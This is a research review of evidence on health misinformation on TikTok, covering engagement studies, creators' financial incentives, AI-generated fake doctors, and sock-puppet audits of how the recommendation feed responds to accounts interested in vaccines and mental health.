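Some of the evidence doesn't support the claim, often made by researchers, that false health videos attract more likes and shares than accurate ones. Zeng and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in engagement between nutrition posts of differing accuracy. Completely inaccurate posts averaged about 57,000 likes, compared with 72,000 for completely accurate posts and 108,000 for mostly accurate ones. The paper's discussion section contradicts these results, stating that completely inaccurate posts got significantly more likes, comments, shares and saves than accurate posts. NutraIngredients' *The TikTok effect on nutrition awareness* (2025) repeated that claim, and Vu and colleagues cite the paper as earlier evidence that weaker claims get more engagement.

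Their own gut-health data are better evidence. After adjusting for follower counts, posting date and several other factors, they estimated that videos with poor claims got 3.4 times as many likes as videos with high-quality ones. Only 21 videos had high-quality claims, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 7.5. In *The Quality of Evidence of and Engagement With Video Medical Claims*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a smaller difference among videos by health professionals. Those with the weakest evidence had 35% more views than those with the strongest.

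Marcon and colleagues also found more engagement for false claims. The 16 videos that criticised sunscreen on health grounds without promoting it averaged twice as many likes as purely promotional videos, three times as many comments and more than four times as many shares. The difference in views could easily have been due to chance. Because the researchers started from the most-viewed videos, they left out those that few people watched, so it is hard to tell from their sample whether false claims increase or reduce a video's views.

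Two other studies found the opposite. *On TikTok, solid health information outperforms misleading videos* (Murphy, 2026) describes a poster by medical students that the American Medical Association showcased. Among the top search results on five disputed subjects, including raw milk and a supposed link between vaccines and autism, the students compared videos that endorsed the false claim with videos that rejected it. Across 176 videos, the accurate ones averaged about 310,000 views and the inaccurate ones 127,000. *Videos in short-video sharing platforms as sources of information on osteoarthritis* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examined 300 Chinese-language videos from TikTok, WeChat and Xiaohongshu and found that higher-quality videos tended to have more likes.

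#### Rating scale, topic or sample?

The rating scale explains much of the osteoarthritis result. Zhang and colleagues used general quality scales rather than counting false claims, and one of those scales awards points for naming the author, citing sources, disclosing interests and giving a date. A false video could meet all four criteria while an accurate 20-second clip meets none. Kang and colleagues found that scores from standard quality tools correlated only weakly with the strength of the evidence.

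Another problem with the osteoarthritis result is that the correlation pools three apps. The TikTok videos had the highest average quality scores and a median of 878 likes, compared with 68 on WeChat and 14 on Xiaohongshu. The apps ranked in the same order for likes and on the quality scale that correlated best with likes. Pooling them could therefore produce a correlation even if quality made no difference to likes within any single app. Doctors also posted 85% of the videos, so the sample could include few creators who sell miracle cures.

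Topic doesn't explain the conflict very well, because studies of the same topic disagree. *Why Don't They Want to Wear Sunscreen?* (Herman, Harb and colleagues, 2026) examined 321 videos tagged #nosunscreen and found almost no relationship between engagement and the reasons creators gave for avoiding sunscreen, with correlations between 0 and 0.10. *Public Interest in Sun Protection and Misinformation* (Bhala, Ambadi and Oldenburg, 2026) found that non-physicians' videos were of lower quality than physicians' videos but had similar engagement. Rohl and colleagues expected misleading PTSD videos to do better than accurate ones, but found no difference in views, likes, shares or comments.

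The choice of sample explains more, mainly because it determines which videos the false ones are compared with. Marcon and colleagues compared attacks on sunscreen with a large number of product recommendations, which give viewers little to argue about. Herman and colleagues compared videos within a hashtag that already signals rejection of sunscreen. The accurate videos in that sample were rebuttals, so they were as much a part of the controversy as the false ones.

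Controversy may attract engagement whichever side a video takes. The sunscreen data offer some support for this, since videos that both promoted sunscreen and raised health concerns got significantly more shares and comments than purely promotional ones, though not more likes. None of these studies tested the idea directly, and it would explain the gut-health result only if the high-quality videos there were also the least contentious.

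#### Likes and views

A video's like count depends on how many people saw it as well as how they reacted. In Haß and Seifert's sample, differences in views accounted for about 81% of the variation in likes. Dividing likes by views gives a better idea of how people reacted. The table does this with the averages reported by Marcon and colleagues and by Murphy.

| Videos | Average views | Likes per 100 views | Comments per 1,000 views |
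|---|---|---|---|
| Sunscreen: promotion only | 2.66 million | 3.6 | 0.27 |
| Sunscreen: health criticism only | 3.29 million | 5.9 | 0.67 |
| Disputed claims: accurate | 310,000 | 8.6 | 2.1 |
| Disputed claims: inaccurate | 127,000 | 6.1 | 3.4 |

The two samples still differ on likes, but in both, false videos got more comments per view. This may not indicate approval, since comments criticizing a video also count. These figures are rough because a few viral videos can dominate an average and the inaccurate sunscreen group contains only 16 videos.

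Neither total likes nor likes per view can show whether false videos have an advantage in the feed. The system ranks videos partly by predicted engagement, so engagement is both a cause and a result of being recommended. If 5% of viewers like each of two videos, but the feed shows one to a million people and the other to 200,000, the first gets 50,000 likes and the second gets 10,000. Likes per view also depend on which people the feed shows a video to. If it shows a false cure mainly to people who already believe in such cures, the video will get more likes per view than it would from a random group. Vu and colleagues say that their data can't separate greater exposure from a greater tendency to like videos. To separate them, researchers would have to show true and false videos to randomly chosen viewers and compare the reactions.

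### What creators have to gain

Many creators of nutrition misinformation have something to sell. Harrison Dupré reports that, of the 100 influencers in the study by Shine and Minehan, 76 promoted supplements, 63 marketed their own books and 46 offered paid advice. Most product promotions in their posts were not disclosed as advertisements. A separate report, *Nutrition Misinformation in the Digital Age*, identified financial incentives for 96% of the Instagram "super-spreaders" it profiled, according to Faunalytics' summary, *How Instagram Influencers Spread Nutrition Misinformation*. Some reportedly earned more than $100,000 a month.

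These percentages would be easier to interpret alongside figures for creators who post accurate information. Vu and colleagues come close by comparing medical and nonmedical creators. They found at least one way of making money on 93% of nonmedical profiles and 86% of medical ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their measure is generous because it counts any external link, even one to a public health agency. The clearest difference was in TikTok's Showcase feature, which pays creators a commission on products and appeared on 63% of nonmedical profiles and 41% of medical ones.

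Advertising and misinformation don't always go together within a video, either. Haß and Seifert found no significant difference in misinformation between videos with and without advertisements (p = 0.33), although they write in their abstract that those with advertisements contained significantly more. Only 11 videos had advertisements. In the sunscreen research, advertising went with sound advice. About 62% of the popular sunscreen videos promoted a specific product, and the great majority encouraged a sound health habit. Under #nosunscreen, Herman and colleagues found overt sponsorship in only 4% of videos. A creator paid to sell sunscreen has a reason to say that people need it, just as one paid to sell a "gut cleanse" has a reason to say that people are full of toxins. Many people who film themselves getting sunburnt seem to do it for a tan or a joke.

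### AI-generated doctors

Creators can now use AI to make videos in which an invented doctor, or an imitation of a real one, gives health advice. The fullest account of this on TikTok is *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* (2026), by the non-profit fact-checking organisation Science Feedback. Its investigators searched for "doctor advice", followed TikTok's suggestions of similar accounts, and within a few hours found 18 accounts posting such videos. Several impersonated real doctors, including the orthopaedic surgeons Paul Zalzal and Brad Weening, who host a podcast. AI-detection software generally indicated that the speech was probably synthetic. Most of the accounts did not label their videos as AI-generated, although TikTok's rules require it.

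Some of the advice was false, such as a claim that raw cacao and beetroot can "unclog your arteries". Other advice was closer to exaggeration. A fake version of Weening said that turmeric lowers high blood sugar. Some evidence supports this, but turmeric can't replace diabetes medication. Viewers can't rely on the credentials implied by a video of an AI-generated doctor, although the medical advice in it may be correct.

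Most of the accounts had several hundred thousand followers, and two videos from one of them had more than 14 million views. Unlike the accounts in earlier investigations, most weren't openly selling anything. Science Feedback suggests the operators may want to build an audience first and make money later, by selling the account or through TikTok's Creator Rewards Program. The program requires 10,000 followers, 100,000 views in the past 30 days and videos longer than a minute. Several of the accounts appeared to meet the follower and length requirements, but the investigators did not establish that TikTok had paid any account.

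After Science Feedback sent TikTok the list, the company said it had removed the accounts that broke its impersonation rule. It also said it had found 99.3% of the violating content it removed in the third quarter of 2025 before anyone reported it. That percentage covers only what TikTok removed, so it doesn't show how much the company missed.

Fake doctors also appear on platforms other than TikTok and in languages other than English. In January 2026 the investigative outlet Indicator found dozens of accounts with synthetic doctors, mostly on Instagram, Facebook and Threads, and the Polish fact-checkers Demagog found invented doctors selling shilajit, a supplement with no proven medical use. All of these investigators went looking for fake doctors, so they could show that such videos are easy to find and can reach millions of people, but not what share of health videos they make up.

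### From a sample of videos to what people see

Most of these studies give a false video that nobody watches the same weight as one with 10 million views. The sunscreen study includes enough detail to correct for this. The 58 videos that raised health concerns make up 6.0% of the sample and, based on average view counts, about 5.2% of its views. The 16 that only criticised sunscreen make up 1.6% of the videos and 2.1% of the views. Weighting by views barely changes the shares in this sample, but it could change them a great deal where a few false videos go viral. Haß and Seifert describe a video with 10.7 million views in which an influencer blamed a contraceptive implant for her pituitary tumour, without scientific support.

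View counts don't show who watched a video or how they found it. Ten million views could come from the For You feed, searches, the creator's followers or repeat plays. The same total could mean that many people each saw one false sunscreen video or that a smaller group each saw dozens. A hashtag sample also leaves out everything else in a person's feed, so researchers can't use it to calculate an exposure rate.

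Samples collected after the fact also miss videos that TikTok has already deleted, and they can include videos that it has barred from the feed but left available in search.

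## How test accounts are used to study feeds, and how far to trust them

To find out what a feed shows, someone has to scroll through it and record every video. Researchers do this with test accounts, known as sock puppets, which they run by hand or with software. They call this kind of outside test of a recommender system an audit. Because they choose what each account watches, they can give two accounts different habits and see how the feeds diverge.

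### One audit, step by step

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 test accounts in September 2025 and January 2026 for *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*. They studied how TikTok treats people interested in contested subjects, such as US politics, the belief that the earth is flat, and vaccination, with cooking as a harmless comparison. The vaccination results belong with the other health audits.

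The team registered new accounts with ages between 18 and 24 and connected them through servers in the United States so that they appeared to be American. The team then used software to seed each account, which means giving it an apparent interest through its first searches and views. The software searched TikTok for phrases on the assigned topic and selected results that matched the account's interest and point of view. It watched each selected video to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. After 25 such videos, it left the account idle for a day to give the recommender system time to respond.

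The account then spent about an hour a day on the For You page, for up to 15 days, following a fixed rule. It watched, liked and bookmarked any video that matched its interest, and skipped everything else after one or two seconds. Skipping instantly might have made the account look automated, while pausing longer might have looked like interest. For most accounts, cooking videos also counted as a match.

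The feeds showed the accounts more than 80,000 different videos, too many for people to rate, so a language model, GPT-4.1, labelled each one from its caption and a transcript of its sound. The researchers then calculated the share of the feed that was on topic in each half hour of scrolling, and how that share changed over the days.

During seeding, some accounts watched 25 cooking videos and 25 on a contested topic. Videos on either topic quickly rose to about 70% of their feeds, and nearly all of those were about cooking. In accounts seeded only with US politics, political videos remained more common than cooking videos, which settled at around a quarter of the feed. TikTok may treat the topics differently, or it may have more popular cooking videos. Without the cooking comparison, the researchers would have seen only that some contested topics were rare.

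In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran accounts in pairs, with a control account scrolling at the same time as the account whose habit they were testing. Changes in what is popular that week would affect both feeds, so the pairing helps keep them from being mistaken for an effect of the habit.

### How fast and how far a feed adapts

*Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used 42 accounts, each assigned an interest in gaming, food or both. The accounts started scrolling without first searching for those topics. When a video matched its assigned interest, an account liked it, replayed it one to three times and followed its creator. It watched only 5% to 10% of any other video. Most accounts got through about 3,000 videos in a week.

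The feeds responded quickly. The researchers used a statistical test to find when matching videos became more frequent. This happened after an average of 66 videos for gaming and 140 for food. For most accounts, it happened within the first 200 videos, or roughly an hour and a half of browsing. Over the whole run, 67% of the videos shown to gaming accounts were about gaming, and 52% of those shown to food accounts were about food. In the first five gaming accounts the researchers list, food made up 2.3% to 3.6% of videos, so an interest in food raised the share of food videos more than tenfold.

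Even so, about a third of the gaming accounts' feed had nothing to do with gaming. A simple feedback loop can fill nearly the whole feed with one topic, as in the gut-health calculation, but the topic's share of these real feeds levelled off well below that.

Baumann and colleagues found that accounts with more matching videos saw less diverse hashtags, measured as the number of different hashtags divided by the total number. The correlation was −0.92 for gaming accounts, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Some of this is expected, because gaming videos share gaming hashtags and a feed full of them will repeat those hashtags. The accounts also reacted to every match with the strongest signals available, so 200 videos is probably nearer the fast end of what a person would experience.

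### Which action counts most

In 2022, Maximilian Boeker and Aleksandra Urman compared how several user actions affect TikTok's feed. They found that following a creator had the most influence, and that watching a video mattered about as much as liking one. Mosnar and colleagues repeated the work in January and February 2025 and found that watch time had the most influence. If that is right, a feed can be heavily personalised even for someone who never taps anything.

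In the newer tests, finishing a video had little effect on the feed, and playing it twice had only slightly more. Playing it four times clearly raised the share of similar videos. The older research had found that watching more than three quarters of a video had little extra effect. But in some of those older tests, the accounts had watched the videos they were supposed to like for a smaller share of their length than the other videos, which would have given the system the wrong signal.

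TikTok may have changed its system between 2022 and 2025, but the new ranking depends heavily on how the researchers measured personalisation. One of their measures was popularity, on the theory that a feed moves from popular videos to niche ones as it learns a user's tastes. For accounts that liked or followed at random, average popularity fell by 67% between the first 125 videos and the last 125, compared with 18% for their controls. For accounts that watched random videos for longer, it fell by 2%, compared with 38% for their controls. By this measure, likes and follows strongly increased personalisation, while watching for longer reduced it.

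The other measure was how many hashtags the feeds shared. Watching had the largest effect by this measure, but similarity between the watching accounts and their controls fell by only one or two percentage points.

An audit's result also depends on when it stops. In accounts that liked videos on chosen subjects, the share of videos on those subjects fell over roughly the first 1,000 videos, then rose above the share in accounts that showed interest only by watching such videos for longer. Researchers who stopped at 500 videos would have thought that likes did almost nothing to increase that share.

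The team found a further problem when they used European data protection law to request TikTok's records of their test accounts. The watch histories matched what the accounts had done almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most of the accounts. The test accounts had used TikTok's website, and ordinary accounts that used only the website had the same gap. Actions taken in the mobile app appeared in the records as expected. The recommender system may therefore never have received the test accounts' likes and follows, which could explain why watch time seemed to influence recommendations the most.

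Baumann and colleagues also used a browser, so replays may have caused most of the change in their accounts' feeds. If so, the feeds did respond as quickly as reported, but it would be wrong to attribute that speed to the likes. Kaplan and colleagues noted that earlier audits had mainly used the website, and built their test of user controls around the mobile app.

### Letting software find the route

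In all of these audits, the researchers fixed the account's behaviour in advance. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) instead uses software to find which behaviour moves the feed toward a chosen kind of video. The software uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually takes the higher-reward actions more often.

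AutoLike runs on the TikTok app for Android phones. Its user picks a topic and a sentiment, for example mental health and negative. Other models then score each video from 0 to 1 on how closely it fits the topic and from 0 to 1 on how negative it is, so every video is a point in a square. The target is the corner where both scores are 1. The program acts on the current video, by liking or skipping it for instance, and swipes to the next. The reward depends on how close the next video is to the target:

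reward = 1 − (distance to target ÷ √2)

Dividing the distance by the square's diagonal, √2, keeps the reward between 0 and 1. For example, a sad account of depression that scores 0.8 for topic and 0.6 for negativity is about 0.45 from the corner, so its reward is 0.68. A cheerful cat video that scores 0.1 for topic and 0 for negativity gets a reward of 0.05. The program keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth for each kind of video, including the rewards likely to come later. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but it can sometimes pick one at random in case another works better.

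In eight experiments, Le and colleagues showed that the program could steer TikTok's feed toward selected topics and sentiments. In one case it got twice as much negative mental health content as a control run. As a kind of stress test, this can show a regulator how easily, and by which actions, someone could reach a certain kind of feed, but it can't show how many people end up there, because few people scroll with a target in mind.

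Distressing videos can be accurate and hopeful ones can be false, so the program would need a separate accuracy score to find health misinformation. Scoring accuracy is much harder to automate.

### When test accounts fail

The best-known recent audit, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (*Nature*, 2026), concerned politics. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues seeded accounts in three states with Democratic or Republican videos. Republican accounts got about 11.5% more content that agreed with their side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more content from the other side, most of it attacking Democrats.

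*Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that the researchers attempted 567 runs and kept 323, a loss of 43%. They used 21 Samsung phones, each with a false GPS location, and once a week they wiped every phone and started again with a new account. They lost a run if the phone disconnected or TikTok flagged the account as a bot. For a stretch in July and August, the Texas phones went offline while nobody was available to fix them.

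A dropped connection in Texas loses data but probably doesn't bias the result, since it doesn't depend on what an account watches. Bans are more worrying. If TikTok were quicker to ban accounts that watch many videos about dubious cures, the remaining accounts would make the feed seem to contain less misinformation than it did. Ibrahim and colleagues reduced the problem by matching each Democratic account with a Republican one from the same state and week, and cutting the longer viewing record to the length of the shorter. They also dropped pairs in which either account had watched fewer than 150 videos. Matching gives the two groups the same number of accounts and videos, but it can't show what the banned accounts would have seen.

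There is some evidence that TikTok is more likely to ban passive test accounts, which make the most natural controls. It banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards, mostly accounts that had watched videos without liking or following. Baumann and colleagues tried to run accounts with no interests as a baseline, but TikTok removed them, so the researchers had to compare each account with its own early feed and with accounts that had a different interest. Pecher and colleagues, however, lost no accounts.

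A platform could also leave a suspected bot running but show it different videos than it would show a person, and researchers would have trouble noticing. Pecher and colleagues raise the possibility that TikTok gives new automated accounts more unfamiliar videos than it gives other users, which would make personalisation look weaker than it is.

Comparing one pair of accounts proves little, even when both work properly. Mosnar and colleagues ran two accounts that behaved identically and found that their feeds were only 10% alike on a strict measure of shared hashtags. Boeker and Urman had found 35%. Because feeds vary this much, an auditor who compares one account interested in health with one control will nearly always find a difference, and needs repeated runs to tell whether the interest in health caused it.

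Repeating someone else's audit is even harder. Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months on their attempt. The published code for one earlier study lacked essential parts, and the link to another study's code was broken. TikTok's web pages had changed, about one item in four was now an advertisement, and some proxy servers weren't in the country their seller claimed. In Italy, TikTok banned accounts so fast that the team gave up.

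### Are fake accounts too fake?

TikTok objects to audits of this kind, arguing that fake accounts don't reflect how real people use the app. There is a good deal of truth in this. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaAct*, recorded two real users of short-video apps and found that they liked only 6.5% of the videos they saw and had median viewing times of 5 and 7.3 seconds. Two people are too few to generalise from, but neither behaved much like an account that likes and replays every video on its assigned subject. Baumann and colleagues also concede that their bots are a poor imitation of human users.

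Researchers defend test accounts by pointing out that real people's records are also hard to interpret. If a 55-year-old woman sees more videos about menopause supplements than a 25-year-old man, the system may be responding to her age and sex, to what she has watched, or to both, and her records alone can't show which. With test accounts, researchers can change one thing and hold the rest constant.

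*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) took this furthest, though on X rather than a short-video app. The researchers wrote 14 personas from census and political survey data and gave each one 80 accounts. A language model playing the persona decided whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Within each persona, the accounts differed only in the age, gender or location that X could see. If the model played a 55-year-old badly, it did so in all of that persona's accounts, so the mistake should largely cancel out when the researchers compared them.

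On average, changing these details made little difference to what X showed. It did make a difference for particular personas, sometimes in opposite directions, so pooling all the personas would have hidden these effects.

The cancelling argument applies to differences between accounts, not to totals. An audit can give good evidence that lingering on videos about a subject brings more of them, even if no human lingers in exactly that way. TikTok's objection is much stronger against a claim, based on a dozen bots, that a certain percentage of teenagers' feeds is harmful. It also applies to some extent to estimates of an effect's size, because a person who likes one video in fifteen may get a weaker response than a bot that likes every matching video.

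More lifelike test accounts would help. Zhao and colleagues trained software to imitate their two users and ran it on Bilibili, a Chinese video app. After 800 videos, the number of different categories in the feed had fallen by 20% for one imitation and 40% for the other. When they reversed an imitation's viewing habits, so that it lingered on videos it used to skip, the mix of videos changed only partly. Comedy fell from 17.5% to 6.25% of one imitation's feed, but some of the old favourites still appeared.

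The imitations were still rough. For the user who watched for 7.8 seconds on average, the software's predictions were off by about 5 seconds. For the other user, training reduced the error relative to viewing time but left the average error at 19 seconds, the same as an untrained model's.

Ibrahim and colleagues also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users as a check. Republicans were more likely to report seeing content favourable to their side, but Democrats were not, which fits the audit. However, people's memories of their feeds aren't very reliable, and real users also choose whom to follow. Records that users donate to researchers provide a firmer check, but give researchers less control over the conditions.

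Even if test accounts behaved realistically, they would still be new. Each account in the election audit lasted a week, and the team says the audit captured only the earliest stage of a user's time on TikTok.

Results also go out of date. Baumann and colleagues collected their data in the summer of 2024, and the journal version (2026) appeared in February 2026, weeks after the new joint venture took over TikTok's American feed. Around that time Benjamin Guinaudeau, who studies TikTok, told NPR that outsiders could spot a massive change, such as the disappearance of all political content, but that subtle changes were nearly impossible to detect without more data (Allyn, 2026).

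### How labelling errors distort the result

Labeling errors can undermine an otherwise sound audit. This is a particular risk for health misinformation because false claims may be rare in a feed, so mislabeling even a small share of the many accurate videos can produce more wrong flags than correct ones.

Suppose an audit collects 10,000 videos, 2% of which contain a false health claim, and uses a classifier that catches 90% of the false ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 180 videos correctly and 490 wrongly, so most of the flagged videos would not contain a false health claim.

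| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No false claim | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| **Total** | **670** | **9,330** | **10,000** |

Only 180 of the 670 flagged videos, or about 27%, are false. The audit would report an exposure rate of 6.7% when the real rate is 2%.

If researchers know the classifier's error rates, they can correct the total. They subtract the 5% rate of wrong flags from 6.7% and divide by 85%, the difference between the rates at which the classifier flags false videos and accurate ones, which gives 2% again. But a small error in the rate of wrong flags changes the result considerably. If the true rate were 4%, the same 6.7% would imply that 3.1% of videos were false, and if it were 6%, the result would be only 0.8%. Few audits test their classifiers on enough videos to tell a 4% rate from a 6% rate.

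Classifier errors also distort comparisons between accounts. If a second feed had twice as many false videos, 4%, the classifier would flag 8.4% of it, so a doubling would look like an increase of about a quarter. The errors can also create a difference where there is none. For example, two feeds might each have 200 false videos, but one has 6,000 health videos and the other has 1,000. If the classifier wrongly flags a tenth of the accurate health videos and no other accurate videos, it will flag 760 videos in the first feed and 260 in the second. The first feed would appear to have nearly three times as much misinformation.

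Pecher and colleagues tested their classifier on 350 videos, and it identified topics with 95% to 98% accuracy. All of its topic errors were false positives, meaning that it labeled off-topic videos as on topic. Such errors matter little in a test set with many relevant videos, but they could make up most of the count for a topic that almost never appears. Their software also used the labels to decide what to watch. When it wrongly labeled a video as on topic, it counted the video and liked it, which may have led the feed to show more videos like it.

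Classifiers can also lack the information they need. Baumann and colleagues' model was given only captions and hashtags. An earlier version of the election study, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), reports that only 22.8% of the different videos had an English transcript. The researchers used votes from three language models to classify the politics of those videos. They then compared the transcribed videos with a large sample of videos without transcripts and found no significant difference in partisan slant. A health audit would need its own check, since a video that presents a false cure as on-screen text over music has no speech to transcribe.

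Human reviewers can fix part of the problem with a modest amount of work. In the example, they would need to check 670 flagged videos to remove the 490 wrong flags, assuming they agreed on what was false. The 20 videos that the classifier missed are harder to find because they are among the 9,330 unflagged videos. A reviewer who checked 500 of those at random would find about one on average.

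## What test accounts with health interests were shown

Two recent audits of TikTok got very different results, but both could be right, because the researchers chose different topics, made their accounts behave differently and counted different things. In one, mental health videos grew to about 45% of the feed for accounts that lingered on them. In the other, accounts that had just watched 25 anti-vaccine videos got about two vaccine videos each over the next 15 days. Neither audit gives a reliable figure for how often TikTok showed its accounts false health claims.

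### The first audits

In an early report for the US media watchdog Media Matters, *TikTok's algorithm is amplifying COVID-19 and vaccine misinformation*, Little and Richards (2021) described 18 videos that their For You page had shown them. The videos had more than 57 million views in total, or about 3 million each on average. Those views came from users across the app, so they show that TikTok had let some of these videos become very popular, but not how much of anyone's feed was false. The count of 18 doesn't show that either, because it would be 36% of a feed of 50 but less than 1% of a feed of 2,000. The report is good evidence that the feed recommended such videos in 2021, but the count alone can't show that it recommended more of them than a comparison feed would.

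Srba, Moro and colleagues (2022), at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies in Slovakia, ran a more controlled test on YouTube. Their test accounts watched videos promoting misinformation, to see how quickly the recommendations would narrow around it, and then videos debunking the same claims, to see whether that would reverse the change. The team recorded 17,405 different videos from search results, the home page and the recommendations attached to each video. The recommendations did not narrow for every topic, and where they did, watching debunking videos could reverse the narrowing.

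These accounts started by watching false videos, so the audit tested whether YouTube gives more misinformation to people who already watch it, not whether it leads people there from a harmless interest. Other researchers have studied that second question, mostly for politics, and their findings have changed over time. According to Pecher and colleagues, who work at the same institute, early studies found that YouTube's recommendations led to more extreme videos, while some later ones found that they led to mainstream videos. They also cite a large study of YouTube Shorts about the South China Sea dispute and Taiwan's presidential election, in which the recommendations soon shifted to entertainment.

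### Vaccines

The clearest vaccine results in Pecher and colleagues' TikTok audit come from eight accounts. The software seeded four with pro-vaccine videos, using searches such as "vaccine science made simple", and four with anti-vaccine videos, using searches such as "how to detox after a vaccine". In the For You feed, each account then responded to vaccine videos on its own side and to cooking videos, which the team had not used in seeding these accounts.

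TikTok showed the four anti-vaccine accounts an average of about two vaccine videos each over 15 days, counting videos both for and against vaccines. It showed all eight accounts about 10,000 videos, or roughly 1,250 each, so vaccine videos made up less than 0.2% of an anti-vaccine account's feed.

The pro-vaccine accounts got more vaccine videos than the anti-vaccine accounts. The paper gives a total of 126 for all eight accounts, which leaves almost 30 for each pro-vaccine account, or a little over 2% of its feed. The pro-vaccine accounts even got more *anti-vaccine* videos than the anti-vaccine accounts did. The paper gives a figure of 14, apparently per account, and reports no significant difference between the numbers of videos on each side.

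One possible reason is that a doctor rebutting a false claim about vaccines uses many of the same words and hashtags as the person making it, and some of the same people watch both. A system that matches videos on those features could detect a user's interest in the argument but not which side they are on. Labelling errors may also have contributed. The language model identified the side correctly in 90% of 50 test videos about vaccines, so it may have counted some rebuttals as anti-vaccine.

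A video can also be anti-vaccine without making a false claim. The model's instructions covered any anti-vaccination sentiment, as well as claims that vaccines don't work or are dangerous for everyone. The seeding searches included phrases about mandates and personal choice. Someone who objects to a vaccine mandate is taking a political position and may say nothing false about the vaccine.

The audit also has no baseline. The model sorted each account's videos into that account's assigned topic, cooking or "other", so nobody counted the vaccine videos shown to the accounts interested in the flat earth or US politics. The anti-vaccine accounts got fewer vaccine videos than usual if an ordinary new account got ten over the same period, and slightly more if it got none. The audit therefore can't show whether the feed increased or reduced these accounts' exposure to vaccine videos.

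The audit is still fairly strong evidence against the claim that the feed concentrates false health videos for people who show an interest in them, at least for vaccines, on new American accounts, in September 2025. Two videos in 15 days is very few, whatever the baseline. The audit provides less evidence about drift, because the anti-vaccine accounts didn't start from a harmless interest. The pro-vaccine accounts did, and they got some opposing videos, but the researchers saw no particular trend towards either side over the 15 days.

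### Why there were so few vaccine videos

Cooking is the likely explanation, because the accounts liked every cooking video they were shown and the system could easily get more likes by recommending others. In a separate group that the team had seeded with both cooking and vaccine videos, cooking took over the feeds almost completely, and a second round of 25 vaccine videos after three days made little difference.

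But cooking can't explain much of the result in the eight accounts seeded only with vaccine videos. Cooking exceeded half of their feed only towards the end of the audit and made up about 5% of the videos over the whole period, while 94% had nothing to do with either topic. Vaccine videos were also scarce from the first days, when the accounts got very little cooking content, so cooking had few vaccine videos to displace. Accounts seeded with US politics also liked cooking videos, yet politics still rose to between 60% and 80% of their feeds after the first day.

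Another possibility is that TikTok had few vaccine videos to show. To check this, Pecher and colleagues added up TikTok's totals for the ten most common hashtags on each topic. The table compares these totals with the number of on-topic videos the feed showed to each topic's eight accounts.

| Topic | Hashtag total | On-topic videos shown |
|---|---|---|
| US politics | 31.1 million | 5,117 |
| Vaccines | 22.3 million | 126 |
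| Climate change | 1.2 million | 6 |
| Flat earth | 0.6 million | 735 |

(The paper's appendix has lower counts of videos for all four topics, but they rank in the same order.)

The hashtag total for politics is only 1.4 times the total for vaccines, but the feed showed about 40 times as many political videos. Flat earth has the smallest total, yet the feed showed nearly six times as many videos about it as about vaccines. So a topic's overall popularity can't fully explain the difference. It could still explain part of it, because hashtag totals build up over years. Many of the vaccine videos presumably date from the pandemic, and a feed that favours recent videos might have had few to choose from in September 2025. The totals also combine both sides of the argument.

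*How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) found misinformation in more than half of the relevant TikTok results for alternative-medicine searches about breast cancer.

The researchers see signs of suppression. TikTok can leave a video in search while barring it from the For You feed, which would explain why the software easily found 25 anti-vaccine videos through search but the feed then showed the accounts almost none. It would also explain why the pro-vaccine accounts got many more vaccine videos than the anti-vaccine ones. TikTok does intervene in some topics. When the team tried out its search phrases, the app sometimes displayed a message that the topic was unavailable. This happened most often for climate change, which also almost disappeared from the feed.

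However, a rule against false vaccine claims wouldn't explain why accurate vaccine videos were rare too. If TikTok was limiting anything, it may have been vaccine videos in general, perhaps because the topic is contentious or because most users skip it. Any such limit was incomplete, since some anti-vaccine videos reached the pro-vaccine accounts.

The audit's design could have turned a modest shortage of anti-vaccine videos into a near-total one, because an account can only like what the feed offers it. After 25 videos and a day of waiting, a politics account found political videos in its feed and liked them, which brought more. An anti-vaccine account found no anti-vaccine videos to like, so its only sign of interest was one day of searching, which counted for less as it skipped hundreds of other videos. This is the feedback loop from the gut-health example in reverse, and it could turn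 a small difference in what TikTok offers at the start into a very large difference in the totals two weeks later.

To separate these explanations, researchers could repeat the audit with accounts that also skip cooking videos. If vaccine videos stayed rare, that would rule out cooking as the cause. Outside researchers would find it harder to tell suppression from low supply, because only TikTok knows which videos it has made ineligible for recommendation.

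### Mental health

Jamie and colleagues found a much stronger response when they audited TikTok's mental health recommendations in the first week of January 2026. They gave 30 new accounts American internet addresses and had each one make two searches on the first day. Half the accounts searched for phrases that expressed distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and the other half for phrases that sought help, such as "mental health advice". Each account watched 14 of the search results for 10 to 15 seconds apiece. It then scrolled through 40 videos a day in the For You feed and never liked or followed anything.

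A language model classified each video as related to mental health or not, which took about seven seconds. Each account then followed a viewing habit assigned by the researchers. *Engaged* accounts stayed on mental health videos for another 25 seconds and skipped the rest. *Avoidant* accounts did the opposite. *Passive* accounts watched every video for six to eight seconds. The table shows the average percentages for each habit and type of search.

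| Habit | First searches | Labelled mental health | Labelled potentially harmful: all videos | Labelled potentially harmful: feed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | Distress | 45.3% | 27.2% | 41.9% |
| Engaged | Help | 45.4% | 17.8% | 42.9% |
| Passive | Distress | 20.2% | 18.9% | 16.3% |
| Passive | Help | 16.3% | 13.0% | 13.6% |
| Avoidant | Distress | 12.6% | 11.7% | 9.3% |
| Avoidant | Help | 10.9% | 8.8% | 7.7% |

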